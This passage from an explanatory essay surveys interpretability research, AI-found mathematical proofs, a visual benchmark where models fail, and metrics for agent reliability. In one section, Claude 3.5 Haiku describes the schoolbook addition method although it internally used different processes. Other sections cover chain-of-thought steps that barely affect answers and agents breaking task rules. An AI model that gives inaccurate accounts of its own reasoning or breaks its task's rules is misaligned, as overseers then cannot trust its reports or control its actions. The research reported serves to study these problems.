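$$\sin(\omega_k(a+b)) = \sin(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) + \cos(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b).$$
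3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is right, and adds up the scores from several frequencies.

For example, at frequency 1 the number 110 is a rotation of 350.4 degrees and 5 is a rotation of 15.9 degrees. Together they make 366.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 6.4 degrees. The number 2 is a rotation of 6.4 degrees, so 110 + 5 gives 2.

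At one frequency, neighbouring answers score almost the same, with 0.998 for the wrong answer 3 and 1 for the right answer. But at frequency 40, the answer 3 scores −0.61. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks of this kind use between three and eight frequencies. Only the right answer scores well on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by ablation, removing part of the network's activity. If the network adds by rotation, removing the frequencies it relies on should ruin its answers, and removing others should do little harm.

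The network first memorised its training examples, then gradually built the rotation method, and finally removed what it had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the parts needed for the general method appeared inside the network before accuracy on new sums jumped, so a tester who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the network was still memorising.

Other networks have learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator trained to do the sums with pictures. But changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different method.

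### Good routes from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan to see whether a network could learn a map from directions alone. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". One network learned from the shortest routes between places where taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. Another learned from the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third learned from random wanderings.

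The network trained on shortest routes did very well on ordinary tests. Nearly all its turns were legal, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. A probe could also read the current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether the networks had a coherent map. If two partial routes reach the same intersection and are headed for the same destination, the same onward turns should be possible after both. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives all results as percentages. The last four columns show how often the network completed a valid route when each turn had the stated chance of being replaced.

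| Training routes | Probe finds intersection | Same onward turns | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92 | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random | 99 | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The shortest routes averaged roughly 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect about a third of them. About a third of the routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. The probe result did not reveal this problem. The network's activations contained the taxi's location, but the network could not reliably use it to continue from there.

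The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random wanderings. The map included streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they drew a map from correct routes with errors added at the same rate, it looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors do not explain the strange streets. Yet this network handled detours best, so an incoherent map does not always make a network fragile.

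The type of training data seems to have mattered more than the amount. The network trained on routes with traffic had about ten times as many examples as the one trained on shortest routes, but it did worse on detours. Random wanderings include many wrong turns and recoveries, which shortest routes never contain.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between two Othello networks. After forced changes, the network trained on random games played almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. The amount of training data may partly explain the difference, since there were about 140,000 championship games and 20 million random ones.

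### Orbits without Newton's law

A network could have a good internal model for one task but be unable to use it for another. To test this, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the examples fit several. The probe examines the network's answers rather than its activations. The researchers train the network further on a small set of new examples, in which the right answer depends only on the supposed state of the world, and see how it extrapolates to other cases. They repeat this with many small sets. If the network has learned to organise cases by state, it should give similar answers for cases in similar states.

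They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation. The positions followed Newton's law of gravitation,

$$F = G\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. But the network showed little tendency to extrapolate according to the planets' masses, positions and velocities. When the researchers trained it further to predict forces, its predictions were poor.

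They then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the predicted forces. The program produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ but not on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it has different laws for different samples. A simpler explanation is that the program was fitting complicated formulas to bad predictions. Either way, the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could use for a new task.

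The network could still have modelled the orbits without a law of force, as Kepler did with ellipses. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for a model of the orbits in similar networks. They first found a flaw in the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as an unrelated token. The network had to learn which bins were neighbours, but learned this only roughly.

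Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. When a network could use the last 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the dimensions of the ellipse less well.

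The network that used ellipses made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would not favour Newton's law. The comparison is limited because Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits. They also probed the activations without editing them, so they showed what information the networks contained, but not that the networks used it.

### Symbolic structure in language models

Researchers know the exact state of an Othello board or a planet, but it is harder to say what state a language model should track. One possibility is sentence structure. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a model that represented each word as a list of numbers and only added the lists together could not tell the sentences apart. To distinguish them, a model must also record which word is the subject and which is the object.

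McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a study led from Yale, tested whether language models do this in a way that a simple formula can describe. The formula gives each word a list of numbers, $f$, and each role, such as subject, another list, $r$. It multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, a step written $f \otimes r$, and adds up the results:

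$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

Here $W$ and $b$ convert the total into the same form as the model's activations. For example, suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

while "dogs chase cats" has the columns the other way round. Simply adding the two words would give (4, 3) in both cases.

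The researchers fitted the formula to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They then replaced the model's activations for the input with the formula's output at every layer. The model's accuracy on each task stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the original.

They also edited parts of the structure. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model normally answers −14. Replacing the 3 with an 8 in its activations should change the answer to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. In a grammar task, they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model continued as if the original sentence had said "the polite economists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

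A formula with many adjustable numbers might fit activations that have no such structure. To guard against this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without some combinations of word and role, then tested it on those combinations. Except in arithmetic, it did much better than they would expect if the model stored each combination separately. In their other tests, some alternative formulas with more adjustable numbers did worse than this one.

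McCoy and colleagues showed that the model relies on structure close to their formula in the tasks they tested, but they do not conclude that language models contain an exact symbolic system. About a tenth of the edits failed, and the researchers had to choose the roles themselves and use sentences and sums with fixed patterns. They did not show how the model produces that structure or whether it does the same with ordinary text.

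### Explanations in words

A model's explanation of how it got an answer can differ from what happened inside it, so simply asking the model is not enough. In 2025, Anthropic researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a sum with what they found inside the model. To add 36 and 59, the model used two processes in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other computed its last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the only possible answer ending in 5 is 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

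The answer was right, but the explanation did not describe how the model had reached it. Training on text teaches a model how people explain addition and separately rewards any internal process that gives the right answer, but it does not require the explanation to match the process.

Newer tools produce descriptions from the activations themselves. In a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, one copy of a model turns activations into a short English description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can allow accurate reconstruction without being a true account of what the activations do.

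Suppose a description of some activity includes the claims that it occurs with words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activity, so the second could be false without making the reconstruction much worse. Anthropic's own tests partly support this concern. Removing true claims about the input text harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. The tests did not cover claims about what the model was thinking.

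Changing the model's activity is a better check. In an example that Šekrst and Geld take from Anthropic's 2025 work, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced activity that seemed to represent Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the original activity had nothing to do with the state, the swap should not have had this effect.

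Even this evidence depends partly on a second network, trained to imitate the original in a form that is easier to read. The researchers used it to locate the activity, but its internal workings might differ from the original's. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits reduce this problem, because the researchers measured the effect of the edits on the original model.

Descriptions in words can still suggest what to test. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a description of a model's activations showed that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and used the difference to adjust the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Checking a claim about a hidden goal is much harder, because researchers usually have no independent record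 of the goal.

### Many partial models or none

The Othello and modular-addition results are hard to reconcile with the view that networks never form internal models. Edits to the Othello network's internal board worked even in impossible positions, and researchers can write down each step of the rotation method that the modular-addition network uses. The taxi network trained on shortest routes is the strongest evidence for that view, since it could rarely recover from a detour. But it found the shortest route between new pairs of places, so it must have learned something general about the streets.

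A network with many partial models of its task, as in Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, would produce both kinds of result. The Othello network seems to combine a model of the full board with simpler rules for the end of the game, and Claude 3.5 Haiku combined an estimate with a rule for the last digit. However, almost any mixture of successes and failures would fit this explanation unless researchers say in advance where each partial model should fail. For example, if the Othello network uses a rule that most empty squares are legal late in the game, it should make more mistakes in late positions where most empty squares are illegal.

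Results from small networks show what training can produce, but not what it usually produces in the largest models. Researchers can work out which states to look for in a small network because it has one task with known rules. Leading language models perform many tasks, and often nobody knows what their internal model of a task should contain. More varied training data might help them learn general rules, as it seems to have done for the taxi networks, but a larger model can also store more special cases.

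The experiments are also harder to run on larger models. McCoy and colleagues' main experiments covered only six narrow tasks but took more than 3,000 hours of computing on powerful chips. Their model had about 20 billion parameters, less than 1% as many as Kimi K3. Outsiders can't edit the activations of models whose developers keep the weights private.

A hospital with access to its network's parameters could still test a specific claim, such as that the network uses a patient's weight to calculate a dose. Researchers could find the activity that represents weight, change it to represent 80 kilograms instead of 60, and check whether the dose rises by the right amount. If it did, they would know that the network uses weight in the records they tested, but it might not use weight in a record with an unfamiliar layout.

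## New mathematical results and simple failures in the same systems

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics. According to the argument from discovery, the systems must understand some mathematics, because a proof that nobody has written cannot be copied from training data the way the answer to a benchmark question can. In July of that year, however, leading models failed almost every item on a picture test on which people scored 96.1%.

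### A counterexample in geometry

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced along a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. In 1946, Paul Erdős found that a grid can give more pairs if one counts points a longer distance apart, then shrinks the grid to make that distance 1. For example, a step of 1 across and 8 up has length $\sqrt{65}$, and so does a step of 4 across and 7 up, because 1 + 64 = 16 + 49 = 65. Counting every direction, a point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at that distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ therefore gives about $8n$ pairs at distance 1.

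Some larger numbers give more neighbours but need larger grids, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős's construction gives

$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, some arrangement has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, but had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem.

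Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of richer number systems, which behave like grids in more and more dimensions, and projected them onto the plane. If $f$ measures the number of dimensions, there are at most $A^f$ points and roughly $B^f$ pairs or more, where $A$ and $B$ are constants and $B$ is larger. The exponent is therefore at least about

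$$\frac{\log B^f}{\log A^f} = \frac{\log B}{\log A} > 1,$$

which does not fall towards 1 as $f$ grows.

Most specialists had believed the conjecture, so the literature in the training data would have favoured the wrong answer.

### The cost of multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the standard method takes $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply $2 \times 2$ matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting larger matrices into blocks and applying his method repeatedly takes about $n^{2.81}$ operations. For $n = 1024$, this reduces the number of multiplications from $8^{10}$, about 1.07 billion, to $7^{10}$, about 282 million.

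The best possible method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes roughly $n^\omega$ arithmetic operations, where $\omega$ is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It cannot be below 2, because the product has $n^2$ entries. By 2024, researchers had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that 2.25 is achievable. In November, it published another AI-generated proof that no method can do better.

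Maier (2026) outlines the November proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The proof starts with the assumption that a faster method exists. One could then use that method repeatedly to compress a certain kind of network, built from small components, that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate result limits how far such networks can be compressed, and repeated compression would eventually exceed that limit, so the faster method cannot exist.

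Several researchers have since re-proved the October result. The November theorem was checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and Maier found the statement short and readable. The formal statement covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while OpenAI's paper also allows division. Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems.

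Researchers can find a faster method by trial and error, but to prove a lower limit they have to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls that he had not expected proving any limit above 2 to be much easier than proving that P does not equal NP. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Bill Gasarch writes that he had thought 2.25 might stand for a while or be beaten, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it optimal.

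### Search, known methods and checkers

The systems could not have retrieved these answers, but the results do not show how much of the work was search. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who checked the geometry proof, was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one without deep insight, by trying many things and getting lucky.

Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how long a hint an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hint has $k$ bits and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

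$$2^k + t,$$

because an expert without the hint could try all $2^k$ possibilities. Ten bits allow 1,024 hints, which a patient searcher could try, but 40 bits allow about a trillion. Gowers guesses that the geometry problem needed a fairly short hint. An expert would need to be told to look for a counterexample, and later to try number systems of increasing degree.

The November proof is harder to attribute to luck, because no single lucky example can establish a lower limit. Also, if each of its 111 pages required just one choice between two plausible steps, there would be about $10^{33}$ combinations, so whatever searched them must have been good at recognizing promising steps. Mathematicians search too, and that skill is part of what people mean by understanding mathematics.

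Successes alone don't show how often the systems fail. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, points out that the geometry result doesn't reflect all the times AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. A success can also take enormous effort. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI used 10,000 agents to find a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow break down. A low success rate would matter to someone relying on the system, but it wouldn't mean that the new proofs were recalled from memory.

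Much of the geometry proof recombines known methods. The tools for constructing the number systems date from the 1960s, and Alon and colleagues trace other important ideas to earlier papers. Thomas Bloom notes that the result introduces no powerful new geometric tools. He attributes the success to patience with an unpromising approach and knowledge of a vast range of techniques. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* similarly describes an OpenAI proof that started where his earlier paper had stopped and used techniques that specialists in other fields probably knew.

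But the geometry proof was not an obvious combination of known methods. Sawin explains that generalising Erdős's grid to any one richer number system gives exactly Erdős's original result, so nothing suggests that a sequence of such systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and considered increasing the degree, but found the approach intimidating. He warns against calling a proof obvious once it is finished. Arul Shankar credits the model with original, ingenious ideas. People also make most of their discoveries by combining known methods, so recombination alone does not show a lack of understanding.

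Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is more sceptical. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, a model has absorbed many examples of what steps in an argument look like and combines similar steps into a plausible result. This process suits mathematics and programming because a checker can verify results both during training and afterwards.

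OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck replied that the model behind the geometry proof reasoned in words, without using Lean. So a checker probably didn't filter its steps as it worked, but its training could still have relied on checkable problems. The company released only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning. Even a full record might not show how the model reached its proof, because a 2025 study of openly available models found that 30% to 60% of their written steps had minimal effect on their answers.

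If a proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof, it doesn't matter how the system found it. Diagnoses have no equivalent checker, so a doctor has more reason to care how a system reached one. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want right answers for the right reasons so that they can trust a system in domains where they can't check it.

### Following a rope through a picture

ActiveVision tests whether models can keep returning to a picture as they work on a question. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, created 17 kinds of task and tested five examples of each, 85 in all. The tasks fall into three groups:

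- Scanning, such as counting the separate areas of grassland in an aerial photograph.
- Following a path, such as tracing a rope through a tangle and listing the labels it passes.
- Comparing details, such as counting the fabric patches with the same outline as a template.

A program generated the shapes and the correct answer for each task, and an image generator then turned the drawing into a realistic photograph. The shapes and positions were irregular, so that a short description in words would not contain the answer. Three people completed the test, averaging about 34 seconds per question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The models in the second column wrote and ran their own programs to analyse the pictures.

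| | Without tools | With programs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.1 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6 | 37.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 50.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4 | 24.7 |

Without tools, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 8.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5.9%. The test has only 85 questions, so the 95% intervals are wide, at about 6% to 19% for GPT-5.5 and about 1% to 10% for Fable 5. The ranking of the models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between models and people is clear. The scores are from July 2026, and developers have since released newer models.

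The answers can't be worked out from the text of the questions alone, unlike many of those that Asadi and colleagues tested without pictures. When the researchers left out the image, GPT-5.5 answered only 2 of the 85 questions correctly. That test was run without extended reasoning, and at the same setting GPT-5.5 did no better with the image. With maximum reasoning effort, its score rose only to 10.6%, and each question cost nearly a hundred times as much.

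Models undercounted more as the number of objects rose. When tracing a path, they usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, so the requirement that the whole list be right explains little of the failure. When comparing two panels, they tended to report no differences. At medium effort and above, GPT-5.5 missed every difference in two of these tasks.

### Three explanations of the gap

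The models' failure at a simple, unfamiliar picture task is weak evidence that they understand nothing. A blind mathematician would also fail this test, and nobody would conclude that she did not understand her proofs. Anyone who thinks the models understand nothing also needs to explain how they produced long, correct arguments that were not in their training data.

Another possibility is that the models understand some domains and not others. This would fit Freeborn's hypothesis that networks acquire understanding in pieces, and could be explained by training that supplied far more checkable mathematics than practice at tracing ropes. OpenAI's proofs came from internal models that Zhang and colleagues did not test, so the comparison is not between identical systems. However, Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and programming, solved only three of the 85 picture questions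 without tools.

The models may also be failing at perception rather than reasoning. Zhang and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, concluding that the models fail to extract the right visual evidence. Fable 5's improvement from 3.5% to 50.6% supports it. A model must work out what a question asks and how to solve it to write a program that answers it, so misunderstanding the task cannot explain most of the earlier failures.

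Programs helped most with comparing details, because they can crop and measure shapes. Even with programs, Fable 5 solved only ten of the 25 path-following questions, Opus 4.8 three and GPT-5.5 one. In one maze, a program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor, and Claude accepted the resulting path although the error was visible in the picture it had just produced. This could be another failure of perception or a failure to check a doubtful result.

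A better test would give a model the exact coordinates of the rope as text. Zhang and colleagues' program had these coordinates for every picture, but the models received only the picture. If a model could follow the rope from the coordinates without running code, poor perception probably caused its earlier failure. If it still failed, difficulty keeping track of the steps would be at least part of the cause.

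Which explanation is correct matters to a hospital because the remedies differ. Better image processing could correct a failure of perception, but it would not supply missing medical knowledge. In either case, a model's success in mathematics would be weak evidence of how well it reads scans.

### Equal conditions for people and machines

People also fail for reasons unrelated to competence. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that researchers should allow for the same possibility in machines, and should test people and machines under similar constraints, because different constraints can make machines seem less like people than they are. For example, networks confidently identify familiar objects in some patterns that look meaningless to people. When people had to choose from labels like those available to the network,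 they often picked the same one.

Funke and colleagues give another example in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021). Earlier research had found that people's ability to recognise an object drops sharply when a small crop of a picture is made slightly smaller, while networks' ability drops much less. Those researchers had chosen the crops by finding where people failed. When Funke and colleagues instead chose crops by finding where a network failed, the network showed a similarly sharp drop.

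In ActiveVision, people could look at each picture for as long as they liked, while a model without tools received it once, as a fixed sequence of tokens. Models that could use programs had access closer to people's because they could enlarge parts of the picture and look again. They took 12 to 15 minutes per question, about 25 times as long as people, and the best got only half the answers right. Unequal access to the picture therefore explains at most part of the gap between models and people.

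Researchers could also restrict people by showing them each picture for a fraction of a second. If people then undercounted crowded scenes and reported no differences, as the models did, those errors would be signs that they had looked too little, not that they lacked the concepts. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which readers had never looked directly at about 30% of the nodules they missed.

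The same caution applies to the comparison in mathematics, where the model did better than people. Nobody disproved Erdős's conjecture in 80 years, but Bloom thinks most people who worked on it were trying to prove it. Wood believes a group with the nine mathematicians' expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent as long looking for one as the nine spent studying the model's proof. Mathematicians had no particular reason to look for one before the model found it.

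## Measuring reliability

A mathematician with a proof checker can discard a model's hundred failed proofs and keep the one that works. A hospital using a model to set doses usually gets one attempt per patient and has no such checker, so it needs to know how often a single attempt succeeds and whether the model's output indicates when it is likely to be wrong.

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its intended job without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. For a hospital's dosing system, a failure might be a dose more than 10% away from the right one, and the conditions might be adult patients' records in the current format.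 The evidence would have to come from the exact system in use, so the hospital would have to retest the affected parts if it changed the model, its instructions or its tools.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet apply the engineers' definition directly to agents. If an agent reaches the right result through a forbidden step, it is unclear whether it has failed. Nobody can list all the web pages and requests an agent will meet, either. They instead propose 12 measurements in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. These groups recur in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

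### Repeating the same task

To measure consistency, a tester runs each task several times under identical conditions. On the measure that Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency, an agent that succeeds in a share $s$ of its runs on a task scores

$$(2s-1)^2$$

for that task, and its overall score is the average over all the tasks. An agent that solves a task in 4 of 5 runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on it. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and so does a task that it always fails, because both results are perfectly repeatable. The score therefore needs to be read together with accuracy. An agent with 60% accuracy scores 1 if it always solves the same 60% of tasks, but only 0.04 if it has a 60% chance on every task.

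Suppose the agent's true chance of solving the task is 80% on each run, and the runs are independent. In five new tries, it will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.2^5$, or about 99.97%, but all five times with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. The higher figure matters to someone who can check the results and keep the best, while the lower one matters to someone who acts on every result. Some benchmarks now report the lower figure. For example, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes a data-analysis benchmark that gives credit for a task only if all five attempts are correct.

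Five runs are too few to say much about a single task. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from about 38% to 96%, so the chance of five more successes in a row could be anywhere from under 1% to over 80%. Averaging over many tasks reduces this uncertainty, but small numbers of runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. A task that an agent solves half the time should get a consistency score of 0, but with five runs it gets 0.2 on average.

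An agent can also reach the same result in different ways, which makes its work harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues compare the mix of actions in each pair of runs and the order of those actions. For example, an agent might look up a booking, check the refund policy and issue a refund in one run, but check the policy before looking up the booking in another. Both runs contain the same actions, so they score 1 for mix. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the three steps, so they score 0.33 for order.

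The last consistency measure is how much the use of resources, such as money or time, varies between runs of a task. It divides each resource's standard deviation by its mean, averages these ratios, and converts the average $v$ into a score, $e^{-v}$. If runs cost $1 on average with a standard deviation of 50 cents, the score is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61.

### Changing the conditions

Each robustness score divides an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its accuracy under the original ones, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues make three kinds of change:

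- Faults: tools time out, refuse requests or return errors. Each call to a tool has a 20% chance of triggering a fault.
- Environment: the same data arrives in another format. For example, "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM", and a field called `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber`.
- Wording: GPT-4o writes five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations such as "pls".

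The fault test makes 20% of calls faulty, but only about 2% would return an error to the agent. In the published procedure, the testing software first gives each faulty call three chances to recover, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the share of calls that fail is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3. A high score therefore shows that an agent copes with occasional errors, but not that it would cope with a tool that fails often.

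The wording test depends on GPT-4o preserving the meaning of each request when it rewords it. In one published example, GPT-4o changed a traveller's three checked bags to three bags, although this example used a stronger rewording setting than the main results did. An agent would then be right to ask whether to check the bags. Agents may therefore lose some accuracy on reworded requests because the task itself has changed.

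### Confidence and whether it helps

A user can work around an agent's mistakes if the agent signals which results are doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues have each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finishes a task, with the full record of its work available. More direct methods exist, such as reading the probabilities inside the model, but most users of commercial models can't use them.

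Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right. If a network gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 75 are right, the gap is 0.15. To get an overall figure, a tester sorts $N$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b|,$$

where group $b$ has $n_b$ answers, a share $\bar{y}_b$ of them right, and average confidence $\bar{c}_b$. If the network also gave 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 were right, the gap for those would be 0 and the overall error would be 0.075.

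Good calibration alone does not help a user decide which answers to check. A network that is right three times in four and always reports 75% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

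The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of $(c - y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

This is lowest when $c = p$, so a system gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. The table applies all three measures to 100 answers, of which 75 are right.

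| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 75% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 95% on right answers, 30% on wrong ones | 0.11 | 1 | 0.02 |

The network in the last row is less well calibrated than the one above it, but much more useful. A hospital could accept its answers at 95% confidence, send the rest to a doctor, and catch every mistake. Other methods express uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers that has a guaranteed chance of including the right one.

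Rabanser and colleagues use one minus the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability. They intend their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one depends on it because the Brier score includes the term $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's accuracy. An agent that reports 60% confidence on every task and is right 60% of the time scores 0.76. If its accuracy and reported confidence both rise to 90%, it scores 0.91, although its confidence still contains no information about which results are wrong.

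### The frequency and severity of violations

Two agents can fail equally often while one misnames folders and the other deletes them. Rabanser and colleagues use the term "safety" narrowly, for how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm this could do. GPT-4o reads the record of each run and looks for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without checking the customer's identity. It grades their severity, which counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The overall score is

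$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}.$$

An agent that commits four minor violations in 100 tasks gets a safety score of 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. It would get the same score for a single violation of the highest severity, such as destroying a database (1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99). Because an average can hide a rare disaster, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the mean of the other three groups. They recommend treating safety as a requirement that an agent must meet whatever its other scores.

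### Two years of models compared

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents ran each task from two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles a simulated airline customer's request, such as changing a flight, and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state.

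The original airline set has 50 tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of them were faulty, with wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the other 26 with those from the full set. Accuracy was much higher on the sound tasks and measured calibration was noticeably better, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. A bad answer key can therefore distort some measures of reliability as well as measures of ability. For example, if an agent solves all 50 tasks with 95% confidence and a faulty key marks ten as wrong, its accuracy appears to be 80% and it appears overconfident by 15 percentage points.

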